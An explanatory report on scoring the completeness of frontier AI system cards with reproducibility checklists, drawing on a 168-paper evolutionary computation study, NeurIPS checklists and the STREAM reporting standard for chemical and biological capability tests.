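# Scoring the completeness of frontier AI reports with reproducibility checklists

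## Reproducibility checklists and AI model reports

A reproducibility checklist is a fixed list of questions about whether a document contains the information other people would need to repeat an experiment, such as the hardware used or a link to the code. By applying a checklist to a few hundred papers, researchers can measure what share of the details each paper contains and find which details a whole field tends to leave out. Researchers have surveyed work on artificial intelligence (AI) in this way since at least 2018. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, also publish long reports about each new model and the tests they ran on it. These reports resemble research papers, but the companies leave out many details, some deliberately.

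### Reproduction and artifacts

Reproducing an experiment means rerunning it to see whether the reported result recurs. Computing researchers have trouble reproducing one another's results, even though it should be easier in their field than in most. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the apparatus in computing is mostly a machine that people designed and built, unlike in biology or sociology.

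Much of the difficulty in reproducing a result comes from settings that an author can easily forget to report. For example, a program that looks for short delivery routes might start with a random route and keep trying random changes, keeping those that help. A starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence of random choices, so a different seed will probably lead to a different route, perhaps a worse one. The result also depends on the program's parameters, such as the number of changes it tries before it stops, and on the test instances, which here are the particular sets of addresses. If an author writes only "standard parameters, randomly generated addresses", a reader can't rerun the experiment. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026), which applied a checklist to 168 papers on search methods of this general kind, adds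 the computing environment to this list.

Machine learning has its own reproducibility problems. Training usually starts from random values, and Pineau and colleagues cite studies in which new methods lost their advantage when researchers changed those values or tuned the older methods more thoroughly. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* that differences in hardware and software can change results enough to alter a conclusion, particularly when the margin between two methods is small.

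All the details needed to reproduce a study don't fit comfortably in its text, so authors often supply artifacts with it: code, data, raw results and other material that people can inspect or run. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, counts as an artifact any digital object that the authors made for the study or that the study generated. With artifacts, people trying to reproduce the work have much less to guess. The result can still be wrong, because code can contain mistakes and rerunning it will repeat them.

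Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, distinguish three cases by what a second team reuses. A team that runs the original code on the original data needs the most documentation and learns only that this program gives this output. A team that writes its own code and gets the same result on the same data learns something about the method. If it also gets that result on different data, the finding is more general, and the team needs only a description of the method.

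Sources use "reproduced" and "replicated" inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), another team has "reproduced" a result if it used the original authors' artifacts and "replicated" it if it built everything independently. Coakley and colleagues do not distinguish between the two terms.

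### How the checklists came about

Gundersen and Kjensmo studied how well AI researchers document their experiments. They took 400 papers, 100 from each of four conference meetings held between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 325 reported empirical work. They checked the papers for sixteen variables: five about the method, four about the data and seven about the experiment. Averaged over the three groups, the papers documented 24% of the variables. No paper documented all sixteen, or even all five about the method.

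The two researchers concluded that most of the results were irreproducible, but their survey can't support that because, as they say themselves, they did not try to rerun any experiment. For several variables, a paper also had to use an explicit word like "problem" or "hypothesis" to get credit for having one. This rule kept the reading quick and the judgments consistent across 400 papers, but it means that the low scores partly measure phrasing. A paper with a clear research problem could still get a zero for it.

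NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, instead had authors answer the questions. In 2019, after a trial on the previous year's accepted papers, it required everyone who submitted a paper to fill in a checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with room for a comment. The form drew heavily on the journal *Nature*'s checklist for the life sciences. For 97% of submissions, authors said they had clearly described the mathematical setting, algorithm or model. Pineau and colleagues found some other answers harder to believe. For 87% of papers, authors said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics, yet for 36% they judged error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, not applicable. About 40% of authors reported supplying code with the first submission, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions. About a third of reviewers (34%)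 called the checklist answers useful for evaluating a paper.

Other conferences followed, including AAAI and IJCAI, the two that Gundersen and Kjensmo had sampled. Both introduced checklists in 2021, and ICML did so in 2023. ICLR introduced an optional statement in 2022. NeurIPS still requires its checklist, according to its current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026).

It is less clear that the checklists changed researchers' habits. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 papers from these five conferences, published between 2014 and 2024, for seven items. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the rise began before the conferences introduced checklists. For each item at each conference, the study compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after the requirement. The later rate was higher in only 15 of 35 comparisons, about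 what chance would produce. Descriptions of hardware were the exception, especially at NeurIPS. The test is rough (for ICML, the "after" trend rests on two years, and authors choose where to submit), so it does not rule out an effect. Still, there is better evidence so far that checklists can measure documentation than that they improve it.

The rules for ACM's badges, set out in sysartifacts' *Badges*, demand more than a checklist does. For "Artifacts Available", authors must place their material in a public archive. For "Artifacts Evaluated – Functional", evaluators must find it documented, consistent, complete and able to run. "Results Reproduced" requires that people other than the authors have obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts. A checklist can be filled in by reading alone, which makes it practical for thousands of documents, but even a perfect score doesn't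 show that anyone has reproduced the results.

### Completeness score and reporting rate

Two simple ratios turn the answers into numbers. Da Ros and colleagues define both. The completeness score belongs to one document:

completeness score = items answered yes ÷ (items answered yes + items answered no)

The reporting rate belongs to one checklist item, across all the documents:

reporting rate = documents answered yes ÷ (documents answered yes + documents answered no)

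Items marked "not applicable" (NA) count toward neither, so a paper does not lose credit for omitting something that does not apply to it. An example with three imaginary papers and four items shows the arithmetic.

| | Random seed | Parameter values | Test instances | Code | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | yes | yes | yes | no | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Paper B | no | yes | yes | no | 2/4 = 0.50 |
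| Paper C (no randomness) | NA | yes | no | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The reporting rates, calculated down the columns, are 1/2 for the seed, 3/3 for parameter values, 2/3 for test instances and 1/3 for code. Papers B and C have two yeses each, and C scores higher only because the question about seeds does not apply to it. If the rater had marked that item "no", C would also have scored 0.50. The ratios also give every item the same weight, though a missing seed may delay someone reproducing the work by an afternoon and missing code by several months.

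### From model cards to system cards

A model report is a developer's public document about a released AI model and its testing. The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written for a conference in January 2019. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed that developers release each trained model with a "model card" of one or two pages. The card had nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and its core was test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. One of the two example cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs.

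Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for engineers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Companies did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and a company that could not describe its training data in full could give minimal information about it.

The documents, which developers now call model cards, system cards or safety cards, have since grown much longer. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong whose author admits to skipping parts of the card. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a later commentary on the same site, puts the September successor at "200+" pages. Developers also revise the cards after publication.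 Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high", the kind of detail that reproducibility checklists cover. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as a web page, OpenAI added details including which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training.

Developers still describe what a model does well, but much of a system card now concerns whether the model is safe to release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports pre-release tests and reasons partly by comparison with Fable 5. It had judged the risk from Fable 5's alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developer intends) to be very low, and it saw no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*,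 a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that governments and outside experts need such evidence to avoid both too much and too little caution.

### A claim to rerun and a decision to release

NeurIPS expects every submission to include enough information for a stranger to rerun the work, whereas a company writes a model report to defend a decision. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for deployment decisions and Anthropic's promise to release key information about evaluation and deployment without the sensitive details. Neither promise commits the company to letting anyone repeat the work.

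Outsiders usually cannot reproduce the results in a frontier AI report. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Outsiders can pay to use Fable 5 and run any public benchmark on it, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that Fable and Mythos are configurations of one model, and that Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone who reran a biology test on Fable 5.1 might therefore be measuring the safeguards rather than the underlying model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a highly detailed report may not allow outsiders to replicate every result, because the developer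 may have used private model versions, tests or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Some details could also help people misuse the model.

Researchers also withhold data and code from their papers. By Coakley and colleagues' count, 9% of empirical papers in 2024 relied on closed datasets and another 27% used open data without sharing code. Researchers who objected to the NeurIPS code policy cited confidential data, proprietary software and the cost of computing. Yet since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their experiments at least as well as academic papers. Coakley and colleagues suggest this may be because companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. A company writing a model report cannot choose its subject this way, because it has to describe the product it is selling, whose details it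 has the most reason to keep secret.

A "no" on the checklist means something different for a company's model report than for a paper. If a paper omits the number of runs, an outside reader lacks a detail needed to repeat the experiment, and one more sentence would supply it. Adding that number to a model report would not make a rerun possible, but it would still help readers judge how much luck could have affected the score.

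Can different readers apply a checklist designed for research papers to AI model reports, where developers withhold so much, and still agree on the answers? If they can, what does a completeness score of, say, 0.8 mean for a system that no outsider can rebuild?

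## What a checklist found in 168 evolutionary computation papers

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods loosely modelled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, randomly varies and combines them, and discards the worse ones. Researchers use it on problems with too many possible answers to check one by one, such as finding the shortest round trip through 200 cities or scheduling jobs on a factory's machines.

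López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021) explain in *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* that most research in the field relies on experiments because practical algorithms behave in ways too complex for purely mathematical analysis. They also say that researchers tend to look for a bug when their new method does badly but are less likely to look when it does well, and that a bug that handicaps a rival method is just as easy to miss. They found only 8 published corrections among 2,484 papers in the journals they searched. A reader who doubts a result therefore can't count on a correction and may have to rerun the experiment, which requires the details of how it was run.

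### The papers and the questions

Da Ros and colleagues took their papers from the combinatorial optimisation track of the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO). Combinatorial optimisation deals with problems whose solutions are arrangements or selections, such as routes and timetables. The track is one of the conference's oldest, and its papers typically compare randomised algorithms in large experiments that need a lot of documentation. The researchers included the track's full papers from 2016 to 2025 but left out posters, workshop papers and their own work. That gave them 168 papers, with a low of 12 in 2021 and a high of 21 in 2017.

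Their checklist has five dimensions.

| Dimension | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Methodological clarity | Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in near-code); a description of the problem in words and in mathematics |
| Experimental setup | Hardware; test instances; parameter ranges; number of runs; random seeds |
| Results reporting | Evaluation metric; aggregated results; statistical test; significance level |
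| Artifacts | Working link; source code; documentation; whether the code runs |
| Paper metadata | Authors' affiliations; best-paper nomination; supplementary material |

For most items, the rater answers yes, no or not applicable (NA). A few items have their own options, such as "manual" or "automated" for how parameters were set. These items are descriptive and don't count toward the score. Some answers determine others. For instance, if a paper contains no statistical test, the rater answers "no" for the test and NA for its significance level.

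A rater answered "yes" to an item if the paper contained at least some explicit, valid evidence for it. For example, a paper with only some of its test instances available still received a "yes" for test instances. Da Ros and colleagues call this approach conservative, and it does protect authors from unfair accusations of leaving something out. It also raises the scores, so their average of 0.62 probably overstates how complete the papers were.

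The raters were stricter about what counted as evidence. They required something a person could use, such as the list of instances, the files themselves or the seed behind the split. They did not accept a statement that the authors had split their instances at random, or had produced them with a generator they didn't supply.

When a paper came with code, the rater had two hours to set it up and run it. The rater could look things up online but could not ask a language model for help. A "no" for running code therefore means that one person could not get it to work in that time. Someone with more time or the right operating system might have succeeded.

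### Completeness and shared material

The mean completeness score was 0.62 and the median 0.61. Da Ros and colleagues also published the share of yes, no and NA answers for each of 36 items. Based on these shares, about 21 items applied to a typical paper, and the rater answered yes to about 13 of those.

The yearly median fell to 0.57 around 2020 and reached 0.66 in 2022 and again in 2024. To check whether the years differed by more than chance would explain, the researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and compares the ranks across years. The p-value was 0.36, meaning that if nothing had changed over the decade, differences at least this large would appear about 36% of the time.

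The test could easily miss a slow improvement in reporting, because each year contributes at most 21 papers and the test ignores the order of the years.

Of the 168 papers, 62 (36.90%) came with any material beyond the paper itself. These include 11 papers (6.55%) whose links no longer worked when the raters tried them, between November 2025 and January 2026, and 12 that came only with a supplementary PDF. A few more had working links that led to nothing relevant, or only to problem instances. About 22% of the 168 papers had code or data that a reader could open, and half of these had both. Several other papers included a promise to share code or data later or on request, but the raters could find neither.

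The share of papers with additional material also varied from year to year. It fell from 53% in 2018 to 18% in 2019, but the counts were small: ten of 19 papers, then three of 17. The share held at 50% from 2022 to 2024 and fell to 37% in 2025.

Only 14 papers had code or data in a place meant to last, either a public archive such as Zenodo or the conference's own supplementary files. Most of the others relied on links that could break. Even a working link may lead to the wrong version, since programmers keep changing their code after publication. López-Ibáñez and colleagues would accept a development site such as GitHub only if the authors clearly tag the version used in the paper.

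According to GECCO's *ECOM* page, the track's organisers now expect every submission to link to a repository of data or code from the start. Niki van Stein, one of the five researchers behind the checklist study, is one of the track's two chairs. If authors comply, nearly every paper will have a link, but the code behind it may still be incomplete or fail to run.

### Which details go missing

Authors in this track almost always report their results but rarely their seeds. The table shows some of the 36 items, with answers as shares of all 168 papers.

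| Item | Yes | No | NA | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated results | 96% | 0% | 4% | 1.00 |
| Final parameter values | 81% | 4% | 15% | 0.95 |
| Number of runs | 87% | 7% | 6% | 0.92 |
| Aggregated timing | 83% | 12% | 5% | 0.87 |
| Algorithm source code | 20% | 3% | 77% | 0.87 |
| Test instances | 66% | 30% | 4% | 0.69 |
| Hardware | 52% | 43% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Parameter ranges | 37% | 48% | 15% | 0.44 |
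| Tuning budget | 35% | 49% | 15% | 0.42 |
| Artifact provided | 30% | 67% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Random seed, evaluation | 8% | 86% | 6% | 0.08 |
| Random seed, tuning | 4% | 82% | 15% | 0.04 |

Source code and timing have the same reporting rate, 0.87, yet 83% of papers report timing and only 20% supply source code. The source code item applies only where there is an artifact to inspect, so the answer was NA for 77% of papers. Its rate of 0.87 means that authors who shared something usable usually included the algorithm. Anyone who read the rates without the NA column would think that most papers in the field have open code.

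The gaps are also concentrated in a few places. Across all 36 items, about 40% of the noes come from four: the two seeds, the artifact and the supplementary material. Nearly half of the yeses come from seven items that almost every author covers, such as the evaluation metric, the description of the problem and the number of runs. Most authors leave out the same things, which suggests that nobody expects them to include them. The average of 0.62 doesn't show this, because a field could also score 0.62 if every author forgot a different 38% of the details, a problem that more careful proofreading might fix.

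Seeds may not be among the most important things to report. With the original code, seed and computing environment, a reader can repeat a run exactly, which helps in tracking down a discrepancy. But a claim that one algorithm beats another should hold when the seed changes. López-Ibáñez and colleagues go further and see no point in reusing the original seeds when a second team has written its own code. A missing seed does more harm when the authors used it to generate or select their test instances, because nobody else can then recover those instances.

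The missing information on tuning seems to me the more serious gap in the evidence because it bears directly on which algorithm performed best.

Tuning means trying different parameter values and keeping those that work best. Authors nearly always give their final values, but fewer than half state which values they considered or how much effort they spent searching. Only 25 of the 168 papers used an automated tuning procedure.

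Parameter settings can determine which method wins a comparison. López-Ibáñez and colleagues point to competitions between programs that solve logic problems, where the rankings changed substantially once the organisers tuned every program automatically. If researchers tuned a new method for a month and ran the older one on its default settings, the new method may have won because of the tuning. Readers can't rule this out unless they know the parameter ranges and the tuning budget.

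Statistical reporting is also incomplete. About 49% of papers contain a statistical test, but only 14% contain a correction for multiple testing. Making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck, and the correction accounts for this.

Some omissions look more like writing habits than decisions to withhold information. Da Ros and colleagues repeatedly found phrases such as "default settings" and "as commonly done", which insiders may understand but newcomers cannot. Other authors referred readers to an earlier paper or a thesis for essential details, sometimes through a chain of several documents. Page limits encourage this, as López-Ibáñez and colleagues note, and careers that depend on the number of publications do too. Cleaning up code takes time that could go into another paper, and it makes it easier for others to find mistakes in published work.

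### Best-paper nominees

Da Ros and colleagues found little difference in completeness between the 26 papers nominated for a best-paper award and the rest. The nominees averaged 0.64 and the others 0.61, while the ten winners averaged 0.60.

The published figures contain a slip. The paper gives the number of non-nominated papers as 146, but 168 minus 26 is 142, and the test statistic also fits 142. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic U counts the pairs, each made up of one nominee and one other paper, in which the nominee has the higher score (a tie counts as half). They report U = 2121 and a 57.44% chance that a randomly chosen nominee outscores a randomly chosen non-nominee. Dividing the first number by the number of possible pairs should give the second:

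2121 ÷ (26 × 142) ≈ 0.574

With 146 papers the result would be 0.559. The p-value of 0.57 also looks wrong, because a U of 2121 with groups of 26 and 142 gives a p-value of about 0.23. The effect size rounds to 0.57 and may have been reported as the p-value by mistake. Both p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion stands.

Nominees and winners did share additional material more often than other papers. It came with 13 of the 26 nominees (50%) and seven of the ten winners (70%), against 49 of the 142 other papers (34.51%). With only ten winners, a single paper moves their share by ten percentage points, so the 70% deserves some caution. Still, it is odd that the winners shared the most and had the lowest average score. Da Ros and colleagues suggest that the formula may partly explain this, since a paper with an imperfect artifact can score lower than one with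 none.

The awards are not a check on documentation either. According to GECCO's *List of Best Paper Nominations* for 2026, the conference's attendees make the final choice. The checklist study is on that list, in the benchmarking and reproducibility track.

### How 0.62 and 1.79% fit together

The average paper reported 62% of the checklist items that applied to it, but only 3 of the 168 papers (1.79%) came with enough material for someone to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors.

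A hypothetical paper describes its problem in words and in mathematics, and includes pseudocode, test instances, hardware, baselines (the older methods used for comparison), final parameter values and the number of runs. It also defines its metric and reports aggregated results and timing, which brings it to eleven yeses. It gets seven noes because it shares no code or supplementary material, reports no statistical test, and omits both seeds, the parameter ranges and the tuning budget. Its authors tuned the parameters by hand without separate tuning instances, so the remaining items are NA. The paper scores 11/18, or 0.61, which is the median in the study, even though it gives readers no code to run.

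Most papers with artifacts failed a later check. Source code was available for 20% of all papers, but only 12% had adequate documentation for their artifact and only 10% had an artifact that the raters could execute. The artifact was complete for 8% and reusable for 3%. The two-hour limit may have kept some large or awkward packages from getting a yes. Code that fails to run can still be useful, since López-Ibáñez and colleagues argue that even obsolete source code can clear up ambiguities in a paper's description.

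Many more than 1.79% of the papers may give enough detail for another team to test their results by writing its own program. Such a team needs only a good description, and 79% of the papers include pseudocode, 81% give final parameter values and 66% specify at least some test instances. The published figures don't show how many papers have all three, but the share must be between about 26% and 66%. The 1.79% also doesn't measure how many results would hold up.

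### What the raters could not capture

Da Ros and colleagues describe their scores as approximate indicators. A yes/no answer doesn't record how much evidence a paper provides, so a paper with one of its twenty test instances online gets the same yes as a paper with all twenty. Scores also depend on what raters know, since someone familiar with a benchmark may understand a brief reference to it that another rater would not. Written guidelines reduce this problem but don't remove it.

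Each paper gets one score, even if it reports several experiments. If the authors document their first experiment thoroughly and their second hardly at all, the paper can earn its yeses from the first alone under the any-evidence rule, and the score would badly mislead a reader interested in the second. The track also includes both traditional optimisation and newer methods based on machine learning. Authors in these two areas follow different reporting conventions, and the checklist may suit one group better than the other.

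The researchers claim to measure only potential reproducibility, meaning whether a paper appears to include the information needed for a rerun. They did not check whether the reported results were correct.

The researchers filled in the checklist for their own paper and answered yes to 21 items and no to one, the persistent link, which they promised to fix on acceptance. Their score was therefore 21/22, or 0.95. One yes was for reporting a statistical test, and that item is scored the same even if the group size is wrong or the p-value is doubtful. But the researchers published the test statistic along with the p-value, so a reader can see that the two don't match.

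## Choosing the documents and writing the checklist items

Auditors of model reports must first decide which documents to score and which questions to ask about them. Choosing documents was easy in the evolutionary computation study, because a conference paper has a fixed text and the proceedings list every paper in the track. A frontier AI model, by contrast, may come with a system card, a technical paper, a blog post, the company's general safety policy and an outside evaluator's report, and nobody keeps a complete list of these documents.

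### What receives the score

Auditors can score a single test, a document, a model (using everything published about it) or a whole company. This choice changes the score even if the companies publish the same material.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 on each of nine components, such as the limitations of the tests and the evaluators' access to the model. Two of the reports were a research paper and a model card for Meta's Llama 3 models, both from July 2024. The paper averaged 1.11 and the card 0.78. An audit that collected only model cards would give Meta the lower score.

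Four Google DeepMind documents in the same sample scored from 0.56 to 1.44. If an auditor scored the company instead, giving it the best mark that any of the four had earned on each component, it would get 1.56, more than any of its documents. But the documents describe different models, and a thorough account of limitations in the Gemini 1.5 paper doesn't help someone who wants to know about Gemma 2. A company score may be a fair summary of a company's habits, but it is weak evidence about how well the company documented a particular model.

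A whole document can also be too large a unit to score. A system card may describe dozens of tests and, like a paper with several experiments, can earn most of its score from the best-described one. STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, avoids this by grading each test separately. If a report gives the number of runs for one test but omits it for another, only the first test gets credit. Some material, such as the overall conclusion about risk, applies to all the tests and needs to appear only once.

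Scoring each test separately takes more work. By a rough count, a report with ten tests requires about 150 judgements or more, compared with a couple of dozen for scoring the document as a whole. The extra work still seems worthwhile for the tests that matter most to a release decision, because it prevents a company from making up for a badly described weapons test by describing its coding benchmarks well.

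### Information published elsewhere

Under STREAM, a company gets credit only for what its report contains. If a benchmark's paper includes human scores, a company that uses the benchmark gets credit for a human comparison only if its own report repeats those scores. McCaslin and colleagues want the evidence in one place so that readers don't overlook any of it.

Other instruments accept evidence from more sources. Da Ros and colleagues checked each paper's supplement and linked artifacts as well as its text. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies on 100 disclosure indicators, credited information from any public source in 2023.

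The two rules reward different behaviour. If a company gives the number of runs in a blog post but not in its system card, the item scores "yes" under an index that accepts any public source and "no" under STREAM. The company could then raise its STREAM grade by copying one sentence from the blog post into the card, without telling the public anything new.

Copying the sentence still has some value, because the rater has to confirm that the number belongs to this model and this version of the test. Companies do change published tests. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended test for its o3 model. A rater who accepted any public source might count human scores from the multiple-choice version, which would not be a fair comparison for the open-ended one.

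An any-source rule helps companies that keep shared material in one policy document and link to it, and it encourages disclosure in any document. But the rater has to search, so a "no" means only that the rater didn't find the information. Two raters can get different scores if one searches longer than the other.

For each item, an auditor can record whether the report contains the information and, if not, where else it appears. This gives one score for the report alone and another that also counts other documents, and the gap between them measures how scattered a company's disclosures are. The auditor should save a dated copy of every document, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised system cards within a week of publishing them.

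### Companies that published nothing

Staufer and colleagues sampled existing reports, as most studies of this kind do. Such a sample excludes any company that released a model without a report, so the average score describes only companies that chose to publish one.

Averaging scores over only the published reports can make a decline in openness look like an improvement. Suppose five companies each release a model. Four publish reports, which score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fifth publishes nothing. The average is 0.60. If the company that scored 0.3 stops publishing the next year and the other three scores stay the same, the average rises to 0.70, even though the public knows less.

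Counting a missing report as zero would correct the direction of the change, taking the average from 0.48 to 0.42. But the average would then mix how many companies report with how well they do it. It would also depend on who is on the list, since an auditor could lower it as far as they liked by adding small developers with no reports. It is cleaner to start from a list of models released between two dates, look for a report on each, and publish both the share of models that have a report and the average score of those reports.

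Even that list omits models that a company uses only internally. California legislators considered requiring public risk assessments for such models, but according to a legislative analysis, amendments to the bill removed these models from the public disclosure requirements. Companies now send summaries to a state office in confidence, so there is no public document to score with a checklist.

### Carrying the items across

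The evolutionary computation checklist is a reasonable starting point for the items, because a model report also describes experiments whose results vary by chance. Some of its items transfer almost unchanged. Others require information that a frontier company will not supply, so they need substitutes. New items are also needed for topics the original checklist doesn't cover, such as how the company decided whether the model was too dangerous to release, a decision that doesn't arise for a route-planning algorithm.

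| Group | Evolutionary computation item | Item for a model report |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Number of runs | Number of complete runs behind each score |
| Transfers | Evaluation metric | Scoring method, and whether the figure is an average or a best result |
| Transfers | Baselines | People or models used for comparison, and their test conditions |
| Transfers | Statistical test, significance level | Confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty |
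| Needs a substitute | Test instances | Number of questions, their origin and a sample question |
| Needs a substitute | Executable code | Outside access to the tested version of the model |
| Needs a substitute | Final parameter values | Elicitation settings: prompts, tools, sampling, limits on computing |
| Needs a substitute | Tuning budget | Effort spent on elicitation |
| Missing | – | Threat model |
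| Missing | – | Safeguards active during testing |
| Missing | – | Results that would rule a danger in or out |
| Missing | – | Outside evaluators: identity, access, independence |
| Missing | – | Link from the results to the release decision |

The new list leaves out a few of the original items, such as pseudocode and random seeds, which are of little use to readers who can't run the system.

Reproducibility checklist items on uncertainty can be reused for frontier AI reports, but they need careful wording. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government evaluators, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. This interval accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test.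 Running the same 100 questions ten times instead addresses the randomness in the model's answers, and the average of those runs could be very steady even if the questions were unrepresentative. A good item would therefore have scorers check which kind of variation the interval covers.

Baselines in evolutionary computation papers are older algorithms, but in a model report the most useful comparison is often with human experts. Readers need to know who the experts were, how long they had and what tools they could use. Many reports instead compare a new model with its predecessor. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model is only slightly better than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, even after the absolute level of capability has become dangerous.

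Reports need a substitute for the test questions themselves, because publishing the questions can spoil the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen the answers will score too well. Some questions would also help people build weapons. The AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators instead describe how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps supply artificial examples.

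The checklist item on executable code has a loose equivalent for commercial models. When code is available, a rater can try to run the experiment, as Da Ros and colleagues did with a two-hour limit. For a commercial model, the rater can instead check whether outsiders can send questions to the version the company tested. A public product with extra filters doesn't qualify. STREAM has a criterion for identifying the version but none for whether outsiders can use it, so an auditor would have to add one.

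Elicitation means the prompts, tools, sampling and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. It is like tuning in evolutionary computation, where researchers who want their new algorithm to win may tune it more thoroughly than its rivals. A developer testing for a dangerous ability may instead benefit from too little elicitation, because a low score helps to justify release.

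Elicitation can change a model's scores substantially. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which techniques such as giving a model tools raised its scores enough to rival much larger models. Their invented example of good reporting includes a table in which a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with additional supporting software, a higher computing limit and the best of five attempts. A report that gave only the first figure would be accurate but could still mislead, so elicitation is the substitute item I would least like an auditor to drop for brevity.

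### Items that papers never needed

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and which AI abilities they would need. Without one, readers can't tell whether a test is relevant. For example, a quiz on virology facts may reveal little about a threat in which the hard part is laboratory technique.

Safeguards matter because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter blocked its answers. The second case is less reassuring because a determined user may get past the filter.

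A report should also state which scores would have changed the company's conclusion. In one example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has them and leads to more testing. If the company announces the threshold before the test, it can't quietly change it afterwards.

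A checklist item that covers only whether there were outside evaluators is too easy to satisfy. Staufer and colleagues also look for the evaluators' expertise, how the company chose and paid them, and what access and resources they had. Control over publication deserves an item too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A checklist with only one item on outside involvement would score that assessment the same as one published in full.

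The last item in the table connects the tests to a decision, because a model report, unlike a paper, has to explain what the company did in response to the results. It also helps to know how long the safety team had to review the final results, since a team that received them the evening before release can't have studied them closely.

### STREAM's categories and points

STREAM covers many of these items in 28 criteria.

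| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model behind the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key and who checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum score, with uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The qualifications of the human comparison group |
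| Results interpretation | 5 | How long the team had to consider the results before release |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only if people grade the answers, and three only if a model does. Another three apply if there is a human comparison group, and two if there isn't. A multiple-choice test without a human comparison has to meet 19 criteria, and a test with human graders and a human comparison has to meet 23.

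Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it contains the whole minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it contains the minimum but lacks important parts of the rest, and 0 if it misses the minimum. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that gives a confidence interval but not the number of runs gets 0.5. One that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty gets 0, because extra information can't replace the minimum.

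McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

A full point doesn't always mean that the company did the work. A company that never compared its automated grader with human graders, or that tested its model under only one set of conditions, can still get 1 if it admits this and briefly explains why. This fits STREAM's aim of grading reporting and not the quality of the tests, but it can surprise anyone who reads the total as a mark for safety work.

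The standard is also narrow, covering chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It isn't sufficient for uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI help, though McCaslin and colleagues note that such studies can come closer to the real risk. If a report's most important experiment is an uplift study, the report could describe it vaguely and still do very well on STREAM.

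The criteria grew out of an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the STREAM researchers, for reports on tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Three of his colleagues extended it separately, then compared and merged their drafts. They sent the result to 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies, whom they chose for experience with transparency standards, test design or the misuse of chemistry and biology.

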